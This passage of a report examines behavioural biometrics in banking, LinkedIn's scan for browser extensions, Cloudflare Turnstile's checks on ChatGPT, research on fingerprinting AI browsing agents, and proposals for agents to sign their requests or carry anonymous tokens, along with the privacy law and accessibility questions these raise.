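Parkinson and colleagues tested how well typing profiles hold up over time, using data from 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. When the profile and the login came from the same week, the four methods had equal error rates between 14.6% and 27.2%. Seven weeks later, the rates were between 25.5% and 37.1%. The sample was small and the researchers trained their neural networks with limited resources, so a large vendor would probably do better. They also kept the profiles fixed to measure the decay, whereas ASB's system adjusts to changes in behaviour. However, a bank has little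 data for such adjustments if a customer logs in only once every two months.

Mouse movement may work about as well as typing. Bara and colleagues cite two studies in which the rates of false acceptance and false rejection were all between 1% and 2.5%. But all these figures measure how well a system tells one person from another, not how often it mistakes a person for a program, which is the error that matters most to a stranger at a checkout.

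Authentication errors are also spread unevenly across users. Among the 736 typists in *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018), about a fifth had no errors, and a small minority accounted for most of them. The average error rate was about 1%, but three people had rates above 10%. Some of that minority may be easy to impersonate, while others would repeatedly have to prove who they are.

### Disability, illness and age

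Disabled people could easily be over-represented in that minority, but direct evidence is scarce. The contest data can't show whether they are, because the questionnaire asked typists about age, gender, language and typing experience but not disability. The data do cover age. On computers, the best system was right 94.4% of the time for women aged 45 and over, its worst result for any group, compared with 96.8% for men aged 18 to 26. On phones, accuracy was highest for men aged 45 and over. The age effect was therefore small and inconsistent, at least among people who choose to take typing tests, and only about 4% of those the contest tested were 45 or over.

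The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5431635* describes a discrimination complaint by a disabled customer of the British bank NatWest. He wanted to set up a standing order, but NatWest told him he first had to set up biometrics on his phone, which he thought unsafe. This was not behavioural monitoring, but a customer whose movements a detector misclassifies could get stuck in the same way if the bank offers no other route.

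That could easily happen to someone who dictates or pastes passwords, or who uses a screen reader instead of a mouse. A person with Parkinson's disease may move differently before and after taking medication. ASB says that its profiles include the use of assistive technology and adjust over time, which should help customers whose behaviour is unusual but steady. This helps less when a broken wrist or a stroke changes a customer's typing overnight, because a system that adapted fast enough to accept her would also adapt to a thief.

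Checking whether a user is human probably disadvantages disabled people more than checking whether the user is the customer, because it compares their behaviour with the average person's instead of their own past behaviour. The customer check is more accessible but less private, because a bank has to record a customer's tremor to learn that it is normal for them.

The system that BioCatch supplied to NatWest captured more than 500 points of behaviour, including hand tremors, according to a company statement in Biometric Update's *Behavioural biometrics technology helps UK bank combat fraud*. The 2018 New York Times report raised concerns about a hypothetical bank that detects a customer's tremor and is also her insurer. ASB promises its customers not to use such data to assess their eligibility for products.

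### When typing counts as biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about a person's behaviour, as well as their body, as biometric if technical processing makes it "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. A company that uses such data to uniquely identify someone needs explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions, as it would for health data. This rule probably covers a bank's profile of how a customer types, but probably not a check that only separates people from programs, though the ordinary rules on personal data may still apply to that check.

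The New York Times reported that European privacy rules had exemptions for security and fraud prevention, which overstates what the law allows. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but that justifies using only ordinary personal data, not biometric data used to identify someone. A bank could argue that a typing score measures how unusual a login is and doesn't identify anyone.

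European payment rules make that argument awkward. For most online payments, a bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. In 2019 the European Banking Authority accepted typing rhythm and the angle at which a customer holds her device as examples of the third. A bank can therefore ask for a password, check how the customer types it, and count these as two proofs of identity. It would be odd for the same bank to tell a privacy regulator that typing does not identify her.

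The technical standards for these payments also require a very low probability of accepting the wrong person. In Stragapede and colleagues' contest, the best system had to reject 44% of genuine attempts on computers to limit false acceptances to 0.1%, so typing alone looks like a weak second proof. The same standards let banks skip the second proof for some low-risk payments if, among other conditions, they detect no abnormal behaviour by the payer.

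Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the best-known biometric privacy laws in the United States, lets people sue companies directly. But its definition of biometric identifiers includes only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, so it leaves out typing and mouse movement. The act also exempts financial institutions subject to the federal financial privacy law, so it would not help most bank customers even if the definition were broader. California's privacy law does include keystroke patterns.

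New Zealand's rules are the most explicit. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* names keystroke patterns as biometric information, and organisations had until 3 August 2026 to comply. They must assess whether the system is effective and proportionate, and tell people about it before or when they collect the data. The Office's *Privacy Commissioner announces new rules for biometrics* explains that the code also limits the use of biometrics to infer characteristics protected by the Human Rights Act. These include disability, so the code probably limits a bank's ability to infer an illness from a tremor.

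### Secrecy and telling customers

Banks can make a strong case for some secrecy. Biometric Update's *Beyond the password* argues that losses from account takeovers keep rising even though a second login step is now standard in finance. Bara and colleagues describe an attack in which a fake site collects a victim's email address, password and browser fingerprint, which the thief then presents to the real site. Behaviour is harder to steal, though a fake login page could record typing rhythm too. Some tests, such as making the pointer vanish, also reveal less if the visitor expects them.

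Bara and colleagues nevertheless think that vendors hide too much. The scripts they saw mostly collected data and left the analysis to a server, so they see no justification for scrambling the code so that auditors can't read it. They may underestimate how much a list of collected events would help a bot operator, but a bank could give auditors readable code without publishing it.

Hiding the monitoring itself is harder to defend. In the 2018 report, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, complained that companies used these systems "with no notice of any kind". Banks in Australia and New Zealand now give notice. ASB shows customers a pop-up at login when it activates the system. It also publishes what it collects, why, how long it keeps the data (three years) and what happens after a mismatch, but withholds the details of its detection and the name of its vendor. Such a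 notice is of little use to a thief, but it tells customers why the fraud team might call and lets them warn the bank about an injury, such as a broken wrist, that could change how they type.

Telling customers about the monitoring does not give them much choice, however. According to Bankwest's *Helping to protect against fraud and scams* and BNZ's *What behavioural biometrics is*, customers of these Australian and New Zealand banks must accept the collection or give up the app and online banking. They can still use other services, which at BNZ include branches, cash machines and the phone. Such terms would cause trouble for an EU bank relying on explicit consent, because consent must be freely given.

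In November 2025, a New Zealand customer called Ryan objected to a condition like this, arguing that the collection was excessive and that the alternatives were not equivalent to online banking. The Banking Ombudsman's *Privacy Commissioner better placed to consider behavioural biometrics complaint* (2026) records that fraud detection was not unfair in itself, provided that the bank complied with the Privacy Act. The ombudsman left the question of compliance to the Privacy Commissioner.

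Bara and colleagues want every user to have an opt-out. To keep thieves from exploiting it, a bank could accept opt-outs only in a branch and give customers who opt out a physical security key, a small device they plug in to log in. Ryan could then have kept online banking without a profile of how he types.

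## LinkedIn's hidden scan for browser extensions

In early April 2026 Fairlinked, an association of commercial LinkedIn users, accused LinkedIn of spying on its members and called the affair BrowserGate. Its report, *LinkedIn Is Illegally Searching Your Computer*, describes a script that checks visitors' browsers for more than 6,000 extensions, the small add-on programs that block adverts, check grammar or fill in forms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said it was looking for extensions that copy members' data without their consent. Unlike a bank's script that records how a customer types on the bank's own page, LinkedIn's script looks for software that people installed for other reasons, and LinkedIn usually knows their names, employers and job titles.

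### How a page can detect extensions

A web page cannot get a list of the visitor's extensions from Chrome, but it can test for them one at a time. Every extension in Chrome's store has a 32-character ID, and many extensions let web pages load some of their files, such as an icon. A script can request one of those files using the extension's ID. If the file loads, the visitor has the extension. If the request fails, she either doesn't have it or has a version that doesn't share that file.

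LinkedIn's script contained a list of extension IDs, each paired with a file to request. According to Fairlinked, the script could send all the requests at once or space them out, and it could wait until the browser was idle. Fairlinked's report presents the delays as a way to avoid notice, but they also stop thousands of requests from slowing down the page.

Another part of the script searched the page, without using a list, for addresses with the prefix that Chrome reserves for extension files. Extensions often leave these addresses behind when they add a button or a panel. This method finds only extensions that alter LinkedIn's pages, but it can find ones that LinkedIn doesn't know about. These methods all use normal browser functions, as Security Affairs' *LINKEDIN BROWSERGATE* notes, so LinkedIn did not have to exploit a flaw. The scan ran only in Chrome and related browsers, such as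 Edge, Brave and Opera.

Fairlinked also lists 48 device features that the script collected, including the device's address on its local network, the connected cameras and microphones, the battery level, the fonts, and whether the visitor is browsing privately. The count is slightly inflated because four entries identify the browser and the last is the collection process itself. The script encrypted the resulting fingerprint and attached it to later requests, so LinkedIn received it again with every search or profile view.

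Fingerprinting members who have already logged in can show that hundreds of accounts share one device, which suggests that they are fake. The script also recorded whether visitors had turned on Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks sites not to track them, but left the setting out of the fingerprint. Fairlinked treats this as bad faith. LinkedIn may have left it out because a fingerprint lasts longer if it ignores settings that people can change, but it still fingerprinted visitors who had asked not to be tracked.

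### What a list of extensions can reveal

Fairlinked found extensions on the list that may reveal very personal details about their users. PordaAI, which has about 5,000 users, blurs images that conflict with Islamic values. Another extension hides news about Elon Musk, and one with 79 users describes itself as for neurodivergent people. The list also includes 509 job-search extensions with a combined 1.4 million users. An employee who has one may be planning to leave, and would not want her employer to know.

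The scan results could also reveal which companies use LinkedIn's competitors. Apollo, for example, sells sales leads and competes with LinkedIn's own sales product. If several employees of one firm have Apollo's extension, the firm is probably an Apollo customer.

These inferences vary in strength. Fairlinked asserts that anyone with PordaAI is a practising Muslim, but a parent or a curious developer might install it too. The GDPR gives special protection to data "revealing" religion, political opinions or health, and the report cites EU court rulings that data can qualify if it allows such an inference, whatever the company intended. That argument is fairly good for PordaAI but does not work for job searches, which are not among the GDPR's special categories, although The Next Web's *LinkedIn is secretly scanning your browser for 6,000 extensions* (2026) counts them as such. Scanning for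 job-search extensions probably affects far more people than scanning for the religious and political ones, some of which have fewer than 20 users.

### Confirmed, alleged and disputed

beSpacific's *LinkedIn secretly scans for 6,000+ Chrome extensions, collects data* quotes the technology news site BleepingComputer, which ran its own test and saw LinkedIn's site load a script with a randomised filename. The script checked for 6,236 extensions by requesting their files. According to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn is spying on you, according to a new 'BrowserGate' security report*, BleepingComputer also verified that the script collected device data such as memory, screen resolution and battery status. LinkedIn does not deny looking for extensions, so there is little doubt that the scan happened.

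What LinkedIn did with the results is much less certain. Fairlinked alleges that LinkedIn used them to threaten users of rival tools and could use them to map its competitors' customers. The code in the report shows that LinkedIn could link the results to a logged-in member, but that code runs in the visitor's browser, so it cannot show what LinkedIn does on its own servers.

The report also says that LinkedIn sends the scan results to outside companies, including HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company formerly called PerimeterX. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has independently verified this. The code excerpts show LinkedIn loading an invisible frame from HUMAN Security and passing it a timestamp, page and application identifiers, and a scrambled version of a cookie, but not the list of extensions. The frame could collect device data of its own, but the address that loads it contains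 the word "scraping", which fits LinkedIn's explanation better than Fairlinked's.

Tyler Reguly, a researcher at the security company Fortra, disputed the accusation of spying and called the affair "a giant nothingburger". In SecurityWeek's *BrowserGate*, he describes installing a tenth of the 6,000 extensions on the list. One reopened its own tab whenever he closed it, and others changed his home page or added bookmarks. Many could automatically copy data from web pages. From his sample he estimated that LinkedIn could detect only about 2,000 of the extensions, and he argued that a company trying to profile its users would have better methods.

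Reguly's test is good evidence that the list contains a lot of dubious software, but we can learn little from it about the people who use the harmless extensions on the list. LinkedIn learns that a member is looking for a job even if it didn't want to know. Reguly's only criticism was that LinkedIn had not warned members who had potentially harmful extensions. Such a warning would have been a notice of action that helped the person who received it.

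### LinkedIn's defence and its accuser

LinkedIn told BleepingComputer that it looks for extensions that scrape data without members' consent or otherwise break its terms. In a post on the forum Hacker News, quoted by SecurityWeek, the company added that the data helps it understand why an account is fetching an unusual amount of other members' data. It also said, "We do not use this data to infer sensitive information about members."

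Scraping is a problem for LinkedIn. Smalley (2026), in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*, reports that a judge finalised a settlement in September requiring the firms ProAPIs and Netswift to stop scraping the site. LinkedIn had accused them of creating millions of fake accounts, each of which could copy hundreds of profiles before LinkedIn blocked it. Extensions are a useful clue because scrapers and other automated tools often rely on them, as the security vendor Castle explains.

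LinkedIn also said it had restricted the accuser's account for scraping. The Next Web traced Fairlinked to Teamfluence, an Estonian company whose own extension LinkedIn had restricted. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft-Owned LinkedIn Allegedly Fingerprints Visitors and Scans Installed Chrome Extensions* found that two of Fairlinked's board members appear to be Teamfluence executives. Teamfluence says its product can look up the email address and phone number of anyone who likes a LinkedIn post. In January 2026 a Munich court refused Teamfluence an injunction, finding that LinkedIn had not unlawfully obstructed it or discriminated against it.

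The scan happened whatever Fairlinked's motive, since BleepingComputer tested it separately and LinkedIn admits it. But the motive is a reason to be careful with Fairlinked's interpretation. For example, Fairlinked argues that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to other companies' services, legalises tools such as the one Teamfluence sells. LinkedIn has an interest too, because Fairlinked counts 209 competitors of LinkedIn's sales product on the list.

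A sworn statement by Milinda Lakkam, an engineering manager at LinkedIn, complicates the company's defence. PPC Land reports that LinkedIn filed it in a German court case in February 2026. Lakkam said that LinkedIn's models ignore which extensions a member uses, but also that LinkedIn may have acted against members who happened to have one particular extension. Fairlinked calls this a contradiction. Both statements could be true if the models flag accounts for behaviour such as opening thousands of profiles, and the extension causes that behaviour.

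But if LinkedIn can find scrapers by their behaviour, it has less need to scan everybody. It could scan only the accounts that fetch too much data, plus a small random sample for comparison. To learn whether an extension breaks its terms, it could install the extension on its own computer, as Reguly did.

### From 38 extensions to more than 6,000

LinkedIn began scanning for browser extensions long before the scandal. According to Pixel Envy, Dan Andrews documented the scan in 2017, when it covered 38 extensions, and Mark Percival counted 2,953 in February 2026. Fairlinked's figures show faster growth.

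| Date | Fairlinked's count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | 38 (Andrews) |
| 2024 | about 461 | |
| 2025 | about 1,000 in May, 5,459 in December | about 2,000 (cited by BleepingComputer) |
| February 2026 | 6,167 | 2,953 (Percival) |
| April 2026 | 6,222 | 6,236 (BleepingComputer) |

The two counts for February 2026 may be so far apart because LinkedIn was serving different versions of the script to different visitors. Fairlinked describes internal switches that let LinkedIn turn parts of the system on for some users and not others. By every count the list became many times longer, and by Fairlinked's it grew more than thirteenfold between 2024 and February 2026.

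The European Commission brought LinkedIn under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, and Fairlinked's report says LinkedIn responded by searching for users of the tools it was supposed to let in. The timing doesn't fit very well, because most of the growth in the list of extensions came about two years later, between May and December 2025. Pixel Envy notes that LinkedIn also sued two scraping companies in 2025, so the list may have grown along with a campaign against scraping.

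The early list suited that purpose. One of its 38 entries was an extension that checked whether a person on LinkedIn was already in a recruiter's own database. The 2026 list is harder to explain. Fairlinked counts 762 tools made for LinkedIn, 209 sales competitors and 509 job-search extensions, which together make up less than a quarter of the entries. According to Tom's Hardware, the report also found grammar checkers and tools for tax professionals. Some of the remaining extensions will be general-purpose scrapers, which work on LinkedIn without mentioning it.

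It seems more likely that a program compiled the list than that someone at LinkedIn chose a file for each extension, although PPC Land describes the list as carefully curated. Extensions declare which files they share with web pages, so software could collect thousands of IDs and file names without anyone considering what each extension reveals. That would explain how LinkedIn added about 12 extensions a day in early 2026, and why the list included one with only seven users. It would also mean that the religious and political extensions got there by accident. LinkedIn would still be responsible for including them, and a person reviewing the list could have removed them.

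Function creep is the expansion of a measure beyond its original purpose. The evidence here shows that LinkedIn looked for more and more software, but not that it used the results for anything new. The growth is still worrying because the stated purpose sets no limit. Any extension that can read web pages, even a grammar checker, could in principle scrape LinkedIn, so the same reason would justify adding nearly every extension in the store. LinkedIn could also easily find a new use for the data once it has it, and members would have no way of noticing.

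### eBay's port scan

eBay looked for software on visitors' devices before LinkedIn did. In 2020 (some later reports say 2021), researchers noticed that eBay's site was scanning visitors' computers for remote-access programs, which let someone control a computer from elsewhere. These programs wait for connections at numbered points called ports. A script on the page can try to connect to those ports on the visitor's machine and tell from the response whether a program is listening.

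eBay never confirmed its reason, but beSpacific quotes the common view that it wanted to stop fraud from computers that criminals had taken over. That would be a sensible use. A thief who controls the victim's own computer has the right fingerprint, the right IP address and probably a saved password, so the usual checks find nothing wrong. The scan would also flag people whose employer's IT department uses the same software, which makes it a reason for a second check and not for a refusal.

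Fairlinked's phrase "searching your computer" fits eBay's scan better than LinkedIn's. Werd I/O's *LinkedIn Is Illegally Searching Your Computer* objects that LinkedIn checked only for browser extensions. eBay's script looked for programs outside the browser, but only for remote-access tools, which have an obvious link to fraud and reveal little about a person's religion or politics. Both companies kept quiet about their scans. Citibank, TD Bank, Equifax and several other companies used the same script as eBay, so people might have been scanned on unrelated sites too.

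### What members could know

Fairlinked says that LinkedIn's privacy policy does not mention the scan. Pixel Magazine's *LinkedIn ganha em tribunal, mas a extensão do problema fica em aberto* (2026), a Portuguese report, says that the company pointed to a passage about using cookies and similar technologies to collect information on the browser and its add-ons. So LinkedIn gave a general notice, but hardly any reader would guess from it that the site tests for thousands of named extensions. This is another example of Pozen's problem of specification, because LinkedIn disclosed that it collected browser data but almost no one knew that it was searching for a Muslim image filter.

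The secrecy gave LinkedIn little protection against scrapers. The scan worked only if LinkedIn sent the list of extensions to every visitor's browser, so anyone who could read the code could find the list, as Andrews had already done in 2017. The maker of a scraping tool could look up his own extension and stop sharing the file that revealed it. Ordinary members were the least likely to find out. LinkedIn could have published a rule against scraping extensions and told members when it found one, with almost no loss of security.

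### The lawsuits

According to PPC Land, Jeff Ganan, a sales professional from Los Angeles County, sued LinkedIn in federal court on 6 April 2026 on behalf of Chrome users across the United States. *Complaint Ganan v. LinkedIn* (2026) argues that the company used the fight against abuse as "cover" for surveillance that went far beyond what it needed. Another Californian, Nicholas Farrell, brought a similar case.

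Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed both suits on 8 September 2026 in a three-page ruling. He held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete injury a person must show to sue in federal court, because neither had alleged that his extensions passed private information to LinkedIn. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With LinkedIn In Privacy Suits Over Browser Scans* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Ganan "never alleges that he had any extensions installed at all". The judge allowed both men to amend their complaints, according to MLex's *LinkedIn wins dismissal of US privacy allegations over anti-scraping measures* (2026).

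The ruling therefore does not decide whether the scan is legal, but it was not encouraging for the plaintiffs. *LinkedIn Gets 'Browsergate' Proposed Class Actions Thrown Out* (McKay, 2026) reports that Chhabria seemed to agree with LinkedIn that people choose to install extensions, which by their nature expose data to websites. Extensions do expose data, but users don't really choose this, because the developer decides which files an extension shares and few people know that a shared icon lets any site detect it. Ganan's lawyer said he might appeal or file again in a California state court. A California privacy law provides $5,000 per violation without proof of actual harm, so a state court may be the better place for the claim.

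The European case could turn out differently, though McKay described its prospects as unclear in September. Fairlinked says it has started proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, and members can complain to their national data protection authorities. LinkedIn's lead regulator, in Ireland, fined it €310 million in 2024 for using personal data in targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. The EU's rule on reading information from a device applies whether or not the information is private, so a complainant would not face the obstacle that stopped Ganan. LinkedIn would need consent or proof that the scan was strictly necessary for the service, which is hard to show for a scan that looks for grammar checkers.

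## Bot checks on ChatGPT, and AI agents as visitors

Anyone who opened LinkedIn's script could read its list of extensions. The bot check on ChatGPT's website is harder to inspect because its program reaches the browser encrypted. On 29 March 2026 a researcher who writes as Buchodi published an analysis of 377 of these programs, after collecting them from browser traffic and decrypting them. The security vendor Penligent reviews the analysis claim by claim in *ChatGPT and Cloudflare Turnstile*.

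The programs belong to Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the puzzles known as CAPTCHAs. According to Cloudflare's documentation, Turnstile first runs small tests in the background. It may give the browser a calculation that takes almost no computing power for one visit but a lot for millions. It also looks for browser quirks and signs of human behaviour. Some visitors then have to tick a checkbox, but a site can choose an invisible version instead.

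### What the program checks

Buchodi counted 55 properties in three layers.

| Layer | Examples | What a normal result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Graphics chip, screen, fonts, hardware | The visitor probably has a real browser, not a simple script | Whether a person is using it |
| Network | IP address, city, latitude and longitude | The connection looks ordinary | What the visitor intends |
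| ChatGPT page | Data that the page's own code creates as it starts | The page really loaded and started | Whether a person or a program is using it |

The third layer got most of the attention. ChatGPT's website uses React, a common toolkit for building web pages. The server sends a page that looks finished, and the browser then runs code that makes it work and creates some internal data. A script that fetches the page without running the code never creates that data, so a bot has to run the whole ChatGPT page to pass, which costs its operator more than imitating a browser.

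Measuring fonts is probably more intrusive than reading React state, though it sounds less so. Fonts and graphics can single out one computer. If the program only checks that the React data exists, it gets the same result from everyone who has loaded the page.

Buchodi also described a separate component that monitors how visitors interact with the page. The browser sends the result of the Turnstile check in a token with its requests to the chatbot, so OpenAI could in principle connect that result to a logged-in account.

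### What the analysis does not show

The analysis contains no evidence that Turnstile read anyone's prompts. The ChatGPT data Buchodi found concerns how the page starts, not what the user writes. Penligent also found no evidence that either company used the data for advertising. The analysis doesn't establish which parts of the checks are Cloudflare's and which are OpenAI's, so other sites with Turnstile may not run the same checks.

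Buchodi's headline claimed that ChatGPT won't let users type until the check is done. Penligent and a commenter on Hacker News both thought this went further than the evidence. The commenter pointed out that the analysis showed a network request but not a locked text box. Another commenter, who said he had built the first version of Google's equivalent, explained why a site might lock the box. If nobody can type before the script is running, missing typing data suggests a bot rather than a slow connection. Others replied that a site could let people type and delay only the sending.

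### OpenAI's reply and Cloudflare's public statements

In the same Hacker News discussion, a user called MyNameIsNickT, who said he worked on integrity at OpenAI, replied that the checks protect ChatGPT from bots, scraping and fraud. He said they help OpenAI keep offering free access without a login by keeping its limited computing power for real users. He confirmed that OpenAI also checks people who log in, since an account does not rule out automation. He said the team works to minimise false positives, but gave no figure for them.

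A subscriber whose team spends more than $2,000 a month on OpenAI said that he often had trouble with ChatGPT when he used a VPN. OpenAI gives general notice on its help page that it uses CAPTCHAs against bots and spam, and it advises people who see too many of them to check that they aren't using a VPN or unusual browser extensions. The advice is useful, but VPN users who follow it give up a privacy tool to use something they may already pay for.

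Commenters also found it hypocritical of OpenAI to call scraping abuse. One user defended the company, arguing that copying a static page costs its owner almost nothing while every ChatGPT answer uses expensive computing. Another then described a neglected website whose bill had jumped from about $3 a month to more than $800, which he blamed on AI scrapers without saying whose.

Cloudflare says in its documentation, updated in August 2026, that Turnstile doesn't read, keep or pass on anything visitors write on the page, including in messages and forms. That statement covers only Turnstile and may not apply to the component that watches how people interact with ChatGPT.

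Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* describes the data as "minimal" and gives as examples the IP address, how the browser sets up an encrypted connection, the browser's description of itself, and the site the person is visiting. Few readers would guess from these examples that a program might check 55 properties. Cloudflare promises to use the data solely to detect and block bots, which includes improving Turnstile. For improving Turnstile, it acts as a controller, the role that Google gave up for reCAPTCHA in April. The French regulator's exemption for bot checks required that securing the login be the sole purpose, so it might cover blocking bots but not improving Turnstile.

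Some people can't get past the bot checks at all. In May 2026 the developer of an uncommon browser complained in hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026) that Turnstile had been looping endlessly for about a week. According to Turnstile's test page, tools that block fingerprinting "make your browser look like a bot trying to hide its identity". A false graphics chip is also a sign of automation, so the developer was wrong to conclude that the check's only purpose could be tracking. In HypnoticOcelot's Hacker News thread about the post, one user reported passing with the Tor browser and with strict privacy settings in Firefox. Turnstile's explanation was still better than reCAPTCHA v3's silent score, because the developer could see what had gone wrong.

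### Automation without abuse

These checks are designed to admit people and block programs. Search engines also use bots, but a site could allow those with a short list of exceptions. Now AI agents can open a browser, fill in forms and buy things on a person's instructions. Bots make about 57% of all web requests by Cloudflare's count, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives examples of people who no longer browse in the expected way. A chief executive has her browser summarise the news, a fan automates the purchase of concert tickets that go on sale at night, and a visually impaired person uses a screen reader. Cloudflare argues that site operators should consider a visitor's intent and behaviour rather than whether the visitor is a bot or a human. For example, they could check whether traffic is an attack, or whether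 a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify the load it creates.

This is a better question, but answering it may take more monitoring. A site can check in a moment whether a browser is real, but it needs time to judge behaviour. Precursor, a Cloudflare tool launched in 2026, monitors a visitor's whole session.

### Two studies that fingerprint agents

In 2026, two research teams tested whether a site can recognise an AI agent. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that recorded how visitors behaved. They had seven agents book a flight, shop and write a forum post, with about 1,000 visits per agent. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier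 to tell which agent, if any, was visiting.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six agents, including four of the same ones, along with older automation tools. Their 1,383 visits went to test sites with various bot defences. The researchers ignored visitors' behaviour and used what a site can learn as a page loads: the IP address, how the software sets up encryption, and the browser's properties. They made the human visits themselves, on two laptops that also ran some of the agents.

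The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right with how many cases it catches. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Information used | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| IP address and encryption | not tested | 0.79 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | not tested |
| Everything combined | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Browser properties were a weaker signal in Wang and colleagues' study because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude run on the user's own computer and often had identical fingerprints. Agents that run on their maker's servers are easier to recognise. Wang's and Fayolle's teams both found that ChatGPT Agent always reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot.

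Behaviour distinguished the agents from the students more clearly. The students moved the mouse along curved paths and typed slowly and unevenly. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, and their text appeared all at once or at a few hundredths of a second per key. But when Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it hadn't trained on, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser properties added, the score stayed at 0.93 or higher.

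The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems that the detector can reliably recognize people. Wang and colleagues tested it on a fifth of their data, which included only about 110 human visits. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would have about a one in three chance of making no mistakes on so few. The participants were also all undergraduates. Someone who uses voice control or a screen reader may press a button without moving the pointer, just as the agents did. Fayolle and colleagues used only two laptops, which represent even less of the variety among real visitors.

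Better data could fix those problems, but a site still wouldn't know whether a visit is abusive. Suppose a woman who can't use a mouse asks an agent to buy her a train ticket, and the railway's site blocks the agent. The detector correctly identified the visitor as automated, but the site turned away a customer. A more accurate detector would make this happen more often. Wang and colleagues designed their system to detect agents regardless of intent, and Fayolle and colleagues point out that a site may want to let in an agent that is booking a train.

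A site can have fair reasons to refuse even a well-meaning agent. Agents don't look at adverts, and a ticket seller may want buyers to have an equal chance. But a rule like that works just as well when it is public. If the site doesn't publish the rule, the agent may only be able to report that the page didn't work, and its user won't know to phone instead.

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so the researchers think the block relied on Manus identifying itself. If so, the site blocked an agent that identified itself and admitted others that didn't, which gives developers a reason not to disclose that their agents are bots.

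### Agents that sign their requests

sysdesign-wiki's summary of Cloudflare's post describes a trilemma in which a system for limiting visitors can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. On the open web anyone can visit without permission or a name, so a blocked abuser can return as a new visitor. A site that wants accountability has to give up some anonymity or rely on somebody to vouch for its visitors.

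With Web Bot Auth, an agent gives up its anonymity. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs parts of each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the published key. Other programs can easily copy the agent's name but can't produce its signature without the secret key.

Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. Some bot-detection companies, including HUMAN Security and DataDome, have begun to support the signing system. Signing is voluntary, however, and Wang and colleagues list Browser Use, Comet, Skyvern and OpenAI's own Atlas as agents that may not take part.

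A signature identifies the operator but not the customer or the purpose of the visit. A site can use it to publish rules for a particular agent, limit how often it visits and complain to its maker. Signatures suit large companies better than people who run open-source agents at home. Those people would each need their own key, which sites could use to recognise them wherever they went online.

### Tokens that vouch for a visitor

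Anonymous tokens avoid this by having an issuer vouch for the visitor. They rely on a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, and the issuer chooses *d* so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original number.

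1. The browser picks a random token *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*, and returns it.
3. The browser divides by *r*. It now has *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.
4. The site raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

Even if the site and the issuer compared these numbers, they couldn't work out which visitor had received the token. Real systems add further protections.

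The issuer still needs a reason to trust the visitor. With Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, Apple confirms that the device is genuine, which replaces collecting details of the browser, according to Complianz, a maker of privacy software. Turnstile accepts these tokens, but they don't spare everyone from CAPTCHAs. One Hacker News user complained of seeing them constantly while using Apple's service for hiding IP addresses. A genuine phone can also run automated software, so the token doesn't prove that a person is using the phone.

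Newer designs limit how much a visitor can do instead of checking what kind of visitor it is. Sysdesign-wiki's notes on the post list two, ARC and ACT, for people, AI assistants and researchers who each make a few visits and need anonymity. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that would let a site admit the bots it wants, within a rate limit, without linking any request to a particular sender. The railway could then accept the woman's agent without learning who she is. The proposal is a draft submitted for discussion, not a standard.

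### Who decides who gets in

The main objection is that these systems let a few companies decide who can use the web. According to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Cloudflare sells the bot check, keeps the directory of verified bots and promotes the signing system. A commenter in HypnoticOcelot's thread said that the developer of Cromite, a privacy-focused browser, could have fixed its trouble with Turnstile only by joining a Cloudflare programme that required a confidentiality agreement, and had refused to join.

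Anonymous tokens don't remove this problem. They hide visitors from the issuer but don't limit whom the issuer may turn down. One Hacker News user argued that an anonymous proof of humanity could be free and have many issuers. Another answered, "Who attests? What happens when someone can't get attested?" There could in theory be many issuers, but a token is useful only if sites accept it, and sites will tend to accept the issuers they already know. People with old phones or unusual software would be the most likely to go without one.

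Signing depends less on a gatekeeper, because any operator can publish a key. But a signature from an unknown operator doesn't show whether the operator can be trusted, so a site will probably consult a list of approved operators kept by another company. That company could publish its conditions for entry and hear appeals from the operators it rejects. Sites could also offer visitors without a token another way in, such as an emailed code.

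## Monitoring API traffic: the 30-day retention rule and its replacements

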